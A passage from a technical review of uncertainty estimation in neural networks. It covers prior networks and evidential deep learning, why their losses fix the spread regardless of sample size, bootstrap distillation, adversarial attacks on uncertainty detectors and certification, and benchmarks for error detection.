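| Certainty that the coin is fair | 0.693 |

After ten flips, the correct answer has a higher loss than a claim to know the coin's probability of heads exactly. Both losses would be the same for 10,000 flips with 5,000 heads, because the loss depends on the share of heads, not the number of flips.

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) extended this proof to flexible networks with many different inputs, and to networks that predict numbers or counts. When they trained a small network this way, its concentrations were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. They also tried a loss that takes the logarithm of the mean probability instead of averaging the logarithms. This loss depends only on the mean, so it leaves the spread undetermined. Over 40 runs on the same data,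 the concentrations varied widely with the random starting parameters.

### A target that does not depend on the sample size

Practical methods add a penalty for departing from the flat distribution. For $N$ flips, the reverse loss of a prior network, divided by the target strength $\beta$, is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{E}_q[-\ln \pi_{y_n}] + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{flat})$$

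apart from a constant. Bayes' rule minimises the same expression with $N$ in place of $\beta$. If $h$ is the share of heads, the two answers are

$$\text{loss: } \mathrm{Beta}\big(1+\beta h,\; 1+\beta(1-h)\big) \qquad \text{Bayes: } \mathrm{Beta}\big(1+N h,\; 1+N(1-h)\big)$$

A network trained with this loss therefore behaves as if it had seen exactly $\beta$ flips. With $\beta = 100$, an even split gives each side 50 of them:

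| Flips observed | Reverse loss | Standard deviation | Bayes' rule | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | Beta(101, 1) | 0.010 | Beta(2, 1) | 0.236 |
| 5 heads, 5 tails | Beta(51, 51) | 0.049 | Beta(6, 6) | 0.139 |
| 50 heads, 50 tails | Beta(51, 51) | 0.049 | Beta(51, 51) | 0.049 |
| 5,000 heads, 5,000 tails | Beta(51, 51) | 0.049 | Beta(5001, 5001) | 0.005 |

The two agree at 100 flips. The loss produces a distribution that is too narrow for fewer flips and too wide for more. After a single head, the distribution gives heads a probability of 99%, with almost no spread. With $\beta = 1$, even a million flips of a fair coin would leave the distribution at Beta(1.5, 1.5), only slightly narrower than a uniform distribution.

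Shen and colleagues proved the general version. The class-probability vector of an input $x$ has a true value $p(y \mid x)$, and the reverse loss on familiar data is lowest when the network outputs

$$\mathrm{Dir}\big(1 + \beta\, p(y \mid x)\big)$$

This is the averaged target from the derivation of the reverse loss, with the true probabilities in place of the label shares. The sample size doesn't appear in it. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the minimum at every input. With a finite sample, the observed shares replace the true probabilities, as in the coin table.

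The result also covers Belief Matching and posterior networks, which use the same loss on familiar data. The squared error of evidential deep learning also has a fixed target, though one with no simple formula. Strictly, this applies to a simplified version, since Sensoy and colleagues' penalty first removes the evidence for the correct class. The forward loss of 2018 has the same fault, because its minimum also depends only on $\beta$ and the label shares.

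An obvious fix is to let $\beta$ grow with the sample size. Bengs and colleagues considered this and objected that the uncertainty would again be set from outside. The objection is weak for the coin, since setting $\beta = N$ reproduces Bayes' rule exactly, but it is much stronger for images. A classifier trained on 60,000 digits has seen far fewer than 60,000 labels for an old-fashioned 1 with a long upstroke. The right count for an image is the number of training images that are informative about it, which varies by input, whereas $\beta$ is the same for all inputs.

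### An error in the 2022 proofs

Bengs and colleagues had reached part of this conclusion two years earlier in a different way. They stated two theorems about the penalized loss, one that the distribution never concentrates around the true probabilities if $\beta$ is too small, and another that if $\beta$ is too large, a point mass is the best prediction at every sample size, as it is without the penalty.

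Shen and colleagues found that both proofs treat the differential entropy of a point mass as zero, when it is minus infinity. Because the penalty is made of this entropy, a point mass incurs an infinite penalty however large $\beta$ is, so it can't be the minimum, and the second theorem fails. With $\beta = 1{,}000$, a fair coin gets Beta(501, 501), which is narrow but still has a standard deviation of 0.016. The conclusion of the first theorem still holds in a stronger form, since no finite $\beta$ lets the distribution shrink to a point mass.

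The second theorem was meant to show that the loss violates the condition that expected uncertainty must never rise with more data. The theorem fails, but the coin example still shows the violation. With $\beta = 100$, the standard deviation after one flip is always 0.010. After two flips it is 0.010 half of the time and 0.049 the other half, so the expected spread grows.

The simulation in the 2022 paper computed the best second-order distribution for a coin under squared error, and the spread fell with more data. For $\beta = 0.1$, the entropy dropped from 9.96 bits after ten flips to 4.87 after 100,000, compared with 9.97 for the flat distribution. But the simulation seems to have applied the penalty once to the whole sample, as Bayes' rule does, and not once per flip, as the paper's definition requires. For $\beta$ from 0.1 to 10, the entropies depend almost entirely on the product $N\beta$.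 Both 100 flips with $\beta = 10$ and 10,000 flips with $\beta = 0.1$ gave 6.53 bits, matching a direct calculation with a single penalty. The simulation therefore provides no evidence either way about the loss that networks train with.

### The spread of trained networks

Real networks don't reach the minimum of their loss, so their spread could still shrink with more training data. Shen and colleagues checked this by training evidential models on samples of different sizes and measuring the average mutual information on test data. Accuracy rose with sample size while mutual information stayed almost constant, both on image data and on an artificial problem with three clusters of points.

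The fixed target also distorts the estimate of data uncertainty. This estimate should depend only on the true label probabilities, but Shen and colleagues observed that it changed with $\beta$. The size of the error depends on the number of classes. A fair coin has a true entropy of 0.693 nats, and the estimate is close to that, at 0.688 with the usual setting of $\beta = 100$ and 0.653 with $\beta = 10$. But with 100 classes and $\beta = 100$, an unambiguous image gets an estimate of 2.76 nats, when the true value is zero and the maximum is 4.61.

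### Why a better loss would not help

The discussion so far concerns particular losses, but Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) used the theory of scoring rules to argue that searching for a better one is hopeless. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a penalty once the outcome is known. It is proper if reporting one's real belief minimises the expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. Cross-entropy is strictly proper. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% has an expected loss of 0.611 nats, compared with 0.693 for a forecast of 50% and 0.765 for one of 90%. Strict propriety is why ordinary classifiers can learn probabilities from single labels.

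The 2023 paper asks for the same property one level up. Suppose the learner's belief about the class probabilities is a distribution $Q$, and it reports a distribution $\hat Q$. A loss $L(\hat Q, y)$ compares the report with the observed label. The expected loss, judged by the learner's own belief, is

$$\mathrm{E}_{\pi \sim Q}\Big[\sum_y \pi_y\, L(\hat Q, y)\Big] = \sum_y m_y\, L(\hat Q, y)$$

where $m$ is the mean of $Q$. The right side contains nothing else about $Q$. A learner who is sure that the coin is fair and a learner who has never seen it flipped both have a mean of (0.5, 0.5), so every possible report has the same expected loss for both. Whichever report is best for one is best for the other. No loss that compares a second-order distribution with one label can be strictly proper, and this argument needs no conditions on the loss.

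Bengs and colleagues sought a stronger result, using a longer argument. Their theorem for classification shows that a loss can't be proper, even with ties allowed, if it belongs to either of two groups. A loss in the first group changes almost continuously with the report, and is lower exactly when the report gives the observed label a higher mean probability. Losses in the second group are sometimes lower for a report that gives the observed label a lower mean probability, and also meet a condition on the losses for the other labels. This group includes losses with a strong pull towards the flat distribution. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups don't cover every loss.

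The first half of the theorem is too strong as stated. With two classes, the squared error between the label and the mean of the report belongs to the first group, and an honest report minimises its expected value, but so does every other report with the same mean. This makes the loss useless for learning a spread. The practical conclusion still holds, but it follows from the failure of strict propriety.

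Bengs and colleagues argue that the failure occurs because training compares a distribution over probabilities with a label, when it would need to compare that distribution with observed probabilities. They hold that such observations cannot exist even in principle, because the true probability for a given input is constant. They infer that estimating a model's ignorance requires a Bayesian approach, which starts from a prior that affects the estimate.

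Shen and colleagues object that this result applies narrowly, since most methods use a KL divergence to match one second-order distribution to another. The objection is sound for ensemble distribution distillation, where the target consists of many probability vectors, but not for prior networks. A prior network's target is a Dirichlet computed from a single label, so its loss still depends only on the predicted distribution and that label.

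### Retraining as a yardstick

The coin example has an exact Bayesian answer to compare with, but nobody can compute one for a network. Jürgens and colleagues proposed a substitute called the reference distribution. To build it, one draws many fresh training sets of the same size, trains an ordinary classifier on each, and collects their predictions for a given input. The spread of those predictions shows how much the answer depends on which training set was drawn.

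For the coin, the ordinary prediction is the share of heads. Its standard deviation over repeated samples of a fair coin is 0.158 for ten flips, 0.050 for 100 and 0.005 for 10,000. These figures are close to those from Bayes' rule, and the reverse loss with $\beta = 100$ again matches them only near 100 flips.

Jürgens and colleagues then tried a problem with one input variable $x$, where the true probability of the positive class was $0.5 + 0.4\sin(2\pi x)$. Training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, so there were no data between 0.5 and 1. They estimated the reference distribution from 100 training sets at each of three sizes (100, 500 and 1,000 points). A second-order network of the same design, trained with averaged cross-entropy alone, gave very narrow intervals everywhere. Adding the penalty with weight $\beta = 100$ widened the intervals, but they still differed substantially from the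 reference at all three sample sizes, most of all where there were no data. Varying $\beta$ over a wide range didn't remove the mismatch.

Jürgens and colleagues' theorem about the penalized losses is weaker than their experiment. It shows only that, for any data, the network's distribution differs from the reference for some weight and some input, so it doesn't rule out that a well-chosen weight would make the two match. The proof is more informative than the theorem's statement. In it, they rewrite the penalty as a constraint that fixes the total uncertainty over all the training points, which they call an uncertainty budget. The designer sets this budget through $\beta$ without knowing how much uncertainty the data justify. Even if the total is right, the uncertainty could still be wrong for the common digits and the rare ones.

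The reference distribution depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimiser, and Jürgens and colleagues warn against treating it as the true epistemic uncertainty. It also misses errors that all the retrained networks share. If they all classify the letter I as a 1, the reference distribution for that letter is narrow. A network that matched the reference perfectly would measure model uncertainty, but it might still fail to detect an unfamiliar input.

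### Using the spread only to rank inputs

The simplest reply is to drop the claim that the spread measures ignorance but keep using it as a score, since detection needs only a ranking. Jürgens and colleagues accept this and think it probably explains the strong results of evidential methods. They suggest that the scores may work as estimates of how densely the training data lie around an input, but say this needs more research.

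Shen and colleagues make a similar concession when they interpret these models as energy-based detectors. They tested this reading by removing the Dirichlet from the training. In place of the reverse loss they used the squared difference between the logarithms of the network's concentrations and those of the target:

$$\sum_c \big(\ln \alpha_c - \ln t_c\big)^2$$

This loss contains no KL divergence and no distribution over the simplex, yet the networks trained with it detected unfamiliar images about as well as the originals. This suggests that detection does not depend on the learned spread measuring ignorance. The finding that detection generally improves as $\beta$ rises to 10,000 also suggests this, because one image is not plausibly worth 10,000 observations of its label.

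One can defend the original prior network on similar grounds, by denying that the spread has to shrink as data grow. Under Malinin and Gales's 2018 definition, a familiar input has little distributional uncertainty whether the training set holds a hundred images or a million, so a constant spread is not a failure. This defense became harder to maintain in 2019, when Malinin and Gales also called the same quantity epistemic uncertainty. Another problem is that a network has to learn from data which inputs are familiar. After seeing only ten handwritten 7s, it has little basis for deciding whether a crossed 7 belongs with them.

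The reply applies only to uses that depend on ranking. As the example of the rare skin tumour showed, it doesn't justify collecting more data because the mutual information is high, or stopping because it is low. Comparing the spread with the estimated data uncertainty to decide what to do next is equally unsafe, since the designer's choice of $\beta$ determines the size of both.

### Bayesian readings of the loss

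A second group of replies tries to give the spread a statistical meaning. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* uses the tempered posterior behind its loss to describe the whole network. The update raises the label's probability to the power $\beta$, which adds $\beta$ to the observed class's concentration. The network learns to predict the result from the input alone, including how much evidence to add and how to divide it among the classes.

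The paper then asks what the resulting spread means. It shows that for a large precision $\alpha_0$ and a mean with no zero entries, mutual information is approximately

$$\frac{K-1}{2\alpha_0}$$

so it carries the same information as the vacuity, the uncommitted belief in evidential deep learning. For Beta(51, 51) the formula gives 0.0049 nats, which agrees with the exact value to four decimal places. The paper calls this quantity distributional uncertainty, because the parameters of the network are fixed at a single setting. It accepts the earlier criticism that the quantity doesn't vanish with unlimited data.

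Like the first reply, this reading depends on rejecting the premise, but it adds a derivation. It still doesn't justify the size of $\beta$. Statisticians use tempered updates mostly when a loss isn't the logarithm of a probability and its scale is arbitrary. Cross-entropy is the logarithm of a probability, and its ordinary update uses a power of 1.

Methods that count nearby training data, such as posterior networks, address this objection more directly, because they put the sample size back into the formula. This prevents the network from simply matching a fixed target, but only to the extent that the counts are real. In a posterior network, the loss also trains the features, and it still rewards a fixed precision, which the network can approach by tightening its clusters. The sample size in the formula therefore doesn't guarantee that the spread shrinks at the right rate. Shen and colleagues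 found another problem with the features when they trained a posterior network with two features and plotted them. The density model gave high uncertainty to the empty regions, as intended, but the unfamiliar images landed in the same region as the familiar ones.

### Copying networks trained on different samples

Shen and colleagues trace the problem to the step that removed model uncertainty from the 2018 integral. Once a single parameter setting replaces the distribution over settings, the data no longer determine any spread, so the designers have to invent a target. Shen and colleagues instead create that distribution by resampling, then train one network to reproduce it.

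In a method they call bootstrap distillation, Shen and colleagues draw 100 random subsets of the training data, each containing 80% of it, and train an ordinary classifier on each. Unlike the members of an ordinary ensemble, these classifiers also differ in their training data. They then train a single network to copy the 100 classifiers by ensemble distribution distillation.

The mutual information of the resulting network fell steadily as the training set grew, unlike that of the other methods. The next table gives the AUROC of mutual information for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Its Belief Matching scores differ slightly from those quoted earlier for the same experiments because the earlier ones were areas under the precision–recall curve.

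| Unfamiliar test set | Belief Matching | Copy of an ordinary ensemble | Bootstrap distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 97.5 | 95.8 | 97.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.6 | 92.7 | 94.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 87.4 | 89.0 | 89.6 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 98.8 | 95.7 | 98.2 |

Bootstrap distillation was better at detection than the copy of an ordinary ensemble on all four datasets, but it did only about as well as Belief Matching, whose spread doesn't shrink with more data. Good detection is therefore not evidence that a spread measures ignorance.

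On CIFAR-100, Shen and colleagues report a clearer advantage for the distilled networks in detecting unfamiliar images. Bootstrap distillation also classified 65.4% of the test images correctly, compared with 54.3% for Belief Matching. Using low top probability to detect misclassified images gave an AUROC of 85.7% for bootstrap distillation, 82.6% for Belief Matching, and 86.1% for Fisher-EDL, a variant of evidential deep learning that does not use resampling.

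According to this reply, a second-order network doesn't have to learn from labels alone. Bengs and colleagues had written that training would need observed probabilities, which don't exist. The network can instead train on the probability vectors from the 100 classifiers. These are estimates, not true values, but the variation among them is what a measure of model uncertainty should capture.

The size of the spread still needs checking. The classical bootstrap draws as many examples as the original sample has, with replacement. Subsets of 80% drawn without replacement vary less because they overlap heavily. For 10,000 coin flips, the share of heads in such subsets has a standard deviation of 0.0025, while fresh samples of 10,000 flips would give 0.005. The spread shrinks at the right rate as the number of flips grows, but it is half as wide as it should be. For networks, the factor is unknown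 because random starting parameters add disagreement. The Dirichlet copy then distorts the result further.

Resampling also doesn't guarantee anything about unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues say they assume that, with enough data, the classifiers will agree on familiar inputs and still disagree on unfamiliar ones. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs 100 training runs before the copying can start. Detection improved as the number of runs rose from 5 to 100, especially on CIFAR-100.

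### Several labels per input

The impossibility argument assumes one label for each input, so it doesn't apply when inputs have several. Suppose a scanner reduces thousands of handwritten digits to smudges that the network can't tell apart. In one collection, the originals are ambiguous, so an annotator who looks at the paper picks 1 or 7 at random. In another, half of the originals are clear 1s and half are clear 7s, and only the scan is blurred. With one label per digit, the two collections look the same, because half of the labels in each are 1 and half are 7.

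The difference shows up when two annotators label each figure independently. They agree half of the time on the ambiguous originals and always on the clear ones. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, they would agree two thirds of the time. For a pair of labels, the expected loss depends on the average of $\pi_{y_1}\pi_{y_2}$, which involves both the mean and the variance of the second-order distribution. Each further label per figure adds more detail about the distribution's shape. A loss on pairs can therefore distinguish a belief concentrated at 0.5 from one split between 0 and 1, which no loss on single labels can do.

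This also answers the claim that observations of varying probabilities can't exist. The probability is constant for each original but varies among the originals that the network confuses, and the network cannot determine which of them it has received. This ignorance is real, but it differs from ignorance due to a small sample because a better scanner would reduce it and a million more double-labelled smudges would not.

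The approach requires labels that are independent given the original. Two annotators who share a habit of reading hooked strokes as 7 will agree too often, which makes the network's ignorance look larger than it is. Some outcomes can't have a second label, such as whether a particular patient survived. The labels also describe only inputs like those in the training set, so they don't constrain the output for the vav.

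## Inputs altered by an adversary

An adversarial example is an input altered to mislead a classifier. For example, someone could change the scan of a clear 1 by a few brightness levels, choosing the changes so that a postal sorting machine reads a 7. The resulting uncertainty is hard to assign to one of the three kinds. Data uncertainty should be low, because any annotator would label the picture 1. By the 2018 definition the uncertainty is distributional, since ordinary scans don't contain this pattern of changes. But the altered 1 has a right answer among the ten digits, unlike the Hebrew letter vav.

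Malinin and Gales wanted a classifier to give an altered input its correct class but also report high uncertainty, so that the system can catch the attack. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, wanted neither the class nor the uncertainty to change. In the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty Estimation for Independent and Non-Independent Data*, which includes a later version of that study, Charpentier (2024) argues for this second view on the grounds that people usually can't see the alteration and that such a small change presumably carries no meaning.

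If small alterations raise the uncertainty, an attacker can overload the clerks with legible envelopes. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, give the example of a hospital that orders unnecessary tests because someone has raised the uncertainty of its patients' data. An attacker can also lower the uncertainty so that the system accepts an input that a person should have checked.

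### The right class with a lower precision

In 2019, Malinin and Gales used altered copies of the training images in place of the unfamiliar examples. Ordinary adversarial training also adds altered images with their correct labels, but it sets no target for the uncertainty. Their version, which uses the reverse loss, gives natural images a target strength of 100 and altered ones a target strength of 1. For ten classes, the targets are as follows:

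| Input | Target | Precision | Probability of the right class | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural image | (101, 1, …, 1) | 110 | 92% | 0.035 |
| Altered image | (2, 1, …, 1) | 11 | 18% | 0.343 |
| Flat target, for comparison | (1, 1, …, 1) | 10 | 10% | 0.374 |

The correct class of an altered image still gets the highest probability, 18% against 9% for each other class, but the mutual information is almost as high as for a completely unfamiliar input.

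The loss averages the two targets wherever natural and altered images overlap. Malinin and Gales gave the altered images 30 times the weight of the natural ones, so an input equally common in both sets has a target of (5.2, 1, …, 1). The predicted distribution for a natural image therefore also loses most of its precision if the network can't distinguish the image from an altered one.

### What the attacker has to match

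To make a classifier read a 1 as a 7, an attacker has to make the logit for 7 the highest. To evade a detector as well, the attacker has to give the altered image the same uncertainty as a natural one. In an ordinary classifier, the uncertainty depends only on the differences between the logits, but in a prior network it also depends on their overall level. With the classes 1, 4 and 7, the concentrations (1, 1, 100) and (0.1, 0.1, 10) both give 7 a probability of 98%. The mutual information is 0.008 nats for the first and 0.037 for the second, so a detector could catch the second.

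Malinin and Gales argue that the attacker must match every measure of uncertainty that the second-order distribution provides. This overstates the difficulty when the detector uses a single score, because the attacker then only has to make the classifier predict the wrong class while keeping that score at a value the detector accepts.

Malinin and Gales tested two attacks by an attacker who had full knowledge of the network and the detector. One tried to reproduce the natural image's Dirichlet with two classes swapped, and the other tried to reproduce only the swapped class probabilities. The second changed the prediction more often and evaded detection better, which suggests that attackers needn't aim for the whole distribution. Malinin and Gales suggest that the first goal is hard to optimise because sharp Dirichlets at different corners of the simplex barely overlap.

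The main test used the stronger attack and measured its joint success rate. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the predicted class and passes the detector. The detector's threshold is set where the share of successful attacks equals the share of natural images that the detector rejects. The rate can't exceed 0.5, which it reaches when every attack changes the predicted class and the detector is no better than chance.

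On CIFAR-10, the rate after 1,000 attack steps was 0.25 for the prior network. It was 0.5 for an undefended network, for one with ordinary adversarial training, and for Monte Carlo dropout applied to either. On CIFAR-100 the prior network's advantage was smaller, but attacking it still took many more steps than attacking the other models. Attacks prepared on a separately trained copy of the network failed entirely on both datasets.

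A rate of 0.25 is an improvement but would be poor protection, because at that threshold the system rejects a quarter of natural images and still lets through a quarter of the attacks. Malinin and Gales claim only that attacks take more computation. Their main test covered attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, and attacks that limited the overall size of the change were slightly more successful. Malinin and Gales left two other well-known kinds of attack to later work.

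### Four Dirichlet models under attack

Kopetzki and colleagues ran a much wider test on networks without special defences. They compared a reverse-loss prior network, a posterior network, an evidential network and a Dirichlet network trained to imitate an ensemble, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two tables of measurements. Three of the researchers had also developed the posterior network. According to Charpentier's thesis, the study covered more than 138,800 combinations of model, dataset, attack and settings.

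Some attacks aimed to change the predicted class, and others the differential entropy. The size of a change to a picture is its Euclidean length as a vector. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.5 is as large as shifting every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by about two of 256 brightness levels.

The table gives areas under the precision–recall curve for CIFAR-10, with differential entropy as the score. The attacks targeted the predicted class in the first two tasks. In the third, they were designed to make images of house numbers appear in-distribution.

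| Task | Size of change | Prior network | Posterior network | Evidential network | Ensemble copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate correct from wrong predictions | 0 | 92.9 | 98.7 | 97.9 | 97.6 |
| | 0.5 | 37.6 | 7.8 | 10.2 | 18.1 |
| | 2 | 11.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Separate altered from natural images | 0.5 | 55.6 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 57.3 |
| | 2 | 42.2 | 31.6 | 44.5 | 32.3 |
| Separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 | 0 | 54.4 | 81.8 | 80.3 | 82.8 |
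| | 0.5 | 19.5 | 23.3 | 34.6 | 20.8 |
| | 2 | 15.7 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 15.4 |

The collapse in the first task is partly due to the measure, whose chance level is the share of positive cases. Judging by the numbers, the positive cases are the correct predictions, so a successful attack lowers the chance level by leaving few of them. The scores do show that even the most certain predictions are mostly wrong under attack, but not how much the ranking itself deteriorated.

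If the second task has equal numbers of natural and altered images, chance is 50 and the lowest possible score is 31, for a detector that ranks every altered image as more familiar than every natural one. The posterior network and the ensemble copy scored close to 31 when the changes were large. A likely reason is that a strong attack keeps raising the logit of a wrong class, which also sharpens the Dirichlet. In one of the study's examples, altered pictures of a frog were classified as a deer or a bird with a precision at least as high as the original's.

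Weaker attacks were mostly easier to detect, so a good result against them is little evidence that a method can detect stronger ones. The posterior network did detect large changes to the electric motor measurements, with a score of 99.0 for changes of size 4. Kopetzki and colleagues attribute this to its density model, which works better on tabular data like this than on images.

In the third task, chance is about 28 and the lowest possible score is 15.4, assuming the standard test sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and 26,032 house numbers. At size 2, the ensemble copy reached this minimum and the prior network nearly did. Altering the CIFAR-10 pictures to look unfamiliar worked just as well, with scores between 15.4 and 16.9 for all four models. The prior network already detected poorly before the attack, so its results are a poor guide to how a well-trained one would perform under attack.

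### Certificates for an uncertainty score

A certificate is a proof that no attack can succeed by changing the input up to a certain size. A failed attack doesn't prove this, because a stronger one might succeed. Randomized smoothing, the method Kopetzki and colleagues adapted, adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the classifier's majority answer. If the majority is large enough, no change to the input within a calculable radius can overturn it.

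In the 2020 version of the study, the answer was "familiar" or "unfamiliar", depending on whether the differential entropy was above a threshold. CIFAR-10 images counted as familiar and house numbers as unfamiliar. The table gives the percentage of images that received both a correct answer and a certificate, for noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Model | Normal training, familiar | Normal training, unfamiliar | Trained with noise, familiar | Trained with noise, unfamiliar |
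|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network | 83.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 97.5 |
| Posterior network | 23.6 | 99.3 | 63.3 | 93.4 |
| Evidential network | 53.2 | 54.9 | 58.9 | 92.9 |
| Ensemble copy | 63.7 | 27.9 | 68.6 | 86.3 |

A certificate guarantees only that an answer is stable, so a certified answer can be wrong. With stronger noise (a standard deviation of 0.5), the normally trained prior network gave certified correct answers for all of the CIFAR-10 pictures and none of the house numbers, as would a detector that calls everything familiar. At the lower noise level, the posterior network gave certified wrong answers for 74.9% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. Kopetzki and colleagues consider such cases worse than adversarial examples.

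Each threshold was chosen on validation data. Noise can push nearly all the scores to one side of a threshold, which may explain why the models did so well on one group and so badly on the other.

Kopetzki and colleagues concluded in 2020 that robust training helps with either familiar or unfamiliar data, but that high robustness on both is hard to achieve. The prior network's results fit this conclusion. With altered images that targeted the class, it scored 99.8% on familiar pictures and 0% on unfamiliar ones. With altered images that targeted the differential entropy, it scored 1.1% and 99.2%. But training with noise improved both figures for the evidential network and the ensemble copy, so the conclusion is too pessimistic for them, at least at this noise level.

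In the version published in 2021, Kopetzki and colleagues report that adversarial training had only a minor effect, while a different certificate method, median smoothing, made the models significantly more robust. This method comes from *Detection as Regression* (2020), a paper on locating objects in images. It replaces the score with the median of the scores for many noisy copies. For noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and any alteration of size up to $r$,

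$$q_{\Phi(-r/\sigma)} \;\leq\; \text{median after the alteration} \;\leq\; q_{\Phi(r/\sigma)}$$

Here $q_p$ is the value below which a share $p$ of the original noisy scores lie, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 0.25, the attacker cannot move the median below the 31st percentile or above the 69th percentile of the original scores. A system can safely treat an input as familiar if the 69th percentile is below its threshold.

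An earlier method, *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), gives a guaranteed lower bound on the average probability of the predicted class. Averaging suits probabilities because they lie between 0 and 1. Differential entropy has no lower limit, so a few extreme values could shift its average, though not its median, by any amount. Both methods require many passes through the network for each input, which loses the main computational advantage of a prior network.

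### Adversarial training and the ranking of errors

More recent tests give conflicting results on whether ordinary adversarial training also protects uncertainty estimates. Ledda and colleagues find that it does. They measured how far an attacker can raise or lower the entropy of predictions from publicly available robust classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Adversarial training makes predictions less confident and narrows this range. They computed entropy from a single class-probability vector, and note that hardly anyone has studied attacks on measures of epistemic uncertainty.

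Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, tested whether high entropy identifies wrong predictions, and found that gains in accuracy under attack don't reliably make entropy better at this. An uncertainty score that an attacker can barely change may still be bad at ranking wrong predictions as more uncertain than correct ones.

They also proposed EV-AT, a Dirichlet classifier that takes the opposite approach to the 2019 prior network. Its training pushes the concentrations for an altered image towards those for the original, so that neither the class nor the precision changes. The table gives averages over natural and attacked CIFAR-10 images. Accepted errors are the percentage of inputs that the classifier accepts but misclassifies, averaged over all rejection thresholds.

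| Training method | Accuracy | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 68.1 | 7.9 |
| IKL-AT, which also aligns the predictions for natural and altered images | 69.9 | 8.0 |
| TRADES-AWP, which aligns predictions and perturbs the network's parameters in training | 70.3 | 7.7 |
| EV-AT | 71.8 | 6.5 |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from natural images. With basic data augmentation, EV-AT classified 88.2% of natural images correctly, compared with 85.0% for IKL-AT, but it was slightly less accurate under attack (55.4% compared with 56.2%). Its accepted errors under attack were still lower (10.7% compared with 11.3%), so its ranking of errors improved.

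EV-AT compares the logarithms of the concentrations. If no logarithm changes by more than 0.1, the precision changes by at most 11% and each class probability by at most 22%. Aligning only the class probabilities gave an average accuracy of 64.6% over natural and attacked images, compared with 71.5% for the full method with the same augmentation. Without any alignment, the average was 20.1%. Accuracy on natural images was therefore at most about 40%, even if every answer under attack was wrong. Training itself had failed, so this comparison is little evidence about protection against attacks.

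*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) found that when evidential networks are trained on altered images, the result depends heavily on the strength of the penalty for wrong evidence, and that this adversarial training can become ineffective.

*AEGIS* (2026) gives a more favourable result for detection. Its evidential classifier had an entropy of 0.23 on natural images and consistently higher entropy on several types of altered ones. But the house-number test showed that an attacker who knows the score can target it. Sournac and colleagues didn't test this either, because their attacks targeted the predicted class. They also rejected inputs by total entropy, which depends only on the Dirichlet's mean, so their results don't show whether the Dirichlet's spread helps to catch an attack.

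## How uncertainty estimates are tested

A test set of photographs includes labels, but not the true uncertainty of a network's prediction for each photograph. Researchers therefore test an uncertainty estimate on a task it should help with, such as finding a classifier's mistakes, or on simulated data whose true uncertainty they can calculate. Different uncertainty scores do well on different tests, so a method can rank first on one and near the bottom on another.

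### Detecting errors

In error detection, a classifier labels test images of the kind it was trained on, and its mistakes are the positive cases. Malinin and Gales ran this test in 2018 on 15,000 MNIST digits and 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Each cell of the table gives the AUROC, then the area under the precision–recall curve, both as percentages.

| Dataset | Network | Maximum probability | Total entropy | Mutual information | Differential entropy | Error rate |
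|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.0, 26.6 | 98.6, 25.0 | – | – | 0.4 |
| MNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 97.2, 33.0 | 97.2, 29.0 | 96.9, 27.8 | – | 0.4 |
| MNIST | Prior network | 99.0, 43.6 | 98.9, 39.7 | 98.6, 30.7 | 92.9, 25.5 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.4, 48.7 | 92.3, 47.1 | – | – | 8.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 92.5, 48.4 | 92.0, 45.5 | 90.4, 37.6 | – | 8.0 |
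| CIFAR-10 | Prior network | 92.2, 52.7 | 92.1, 51.0 | 92.1, 51.0 | 90.9, 45.5 | 8.5 |

For the prior network, maximum probability did best on both datasets and differential entropy did worst. Malinin and Gales note that maximum probability directly concerns the predicted class, while the other measures describe the whole distribution. The theory of prior networks also predicts this ranking. A network that handles a smudged digit perfectly has a narrow distribution around (0.5, 0.5), so its spread is about as low as for a clear digit, even though it will be wrong half the time. A good measure of spread should therefore miss mistakes caused by ambiguity.

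The evidence is mixed on whether the prior network beat the other two, though Malinin and Gales reported that it did so consistently. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was slightly lower. Its area under the precision–recall curve was higher, but a random detector's area equals the error rate, and the prior network made more errors. A detector with a precision of 33% when 0.4% of the images are errors would have a precision of about 43% when 0.6% are, without ranking the images any better. This could explain most of the gap on MNIST between dropout (33.0) and the prior network (43.6). However, the prior network also had a higher AUROC on MNIST, and AUROC doesn't depend on the error rate.

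A high score shows only that mistakes tend to rank above correct answers, not what caused them. A weak classifier can score well by making many mistakes that are easy to spot. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared nineteen methods, eighteen of them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Evidential and posterior networks were considerably better than the rest at detecting errors on ImageNet, while most methods were within 1.4 points of a plain network. The two lost this advantage when the researchers removed each network's most uncertain images and measured accuracy on the rest, because they classified fewer images correctly to begin with.

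### Selective prediction

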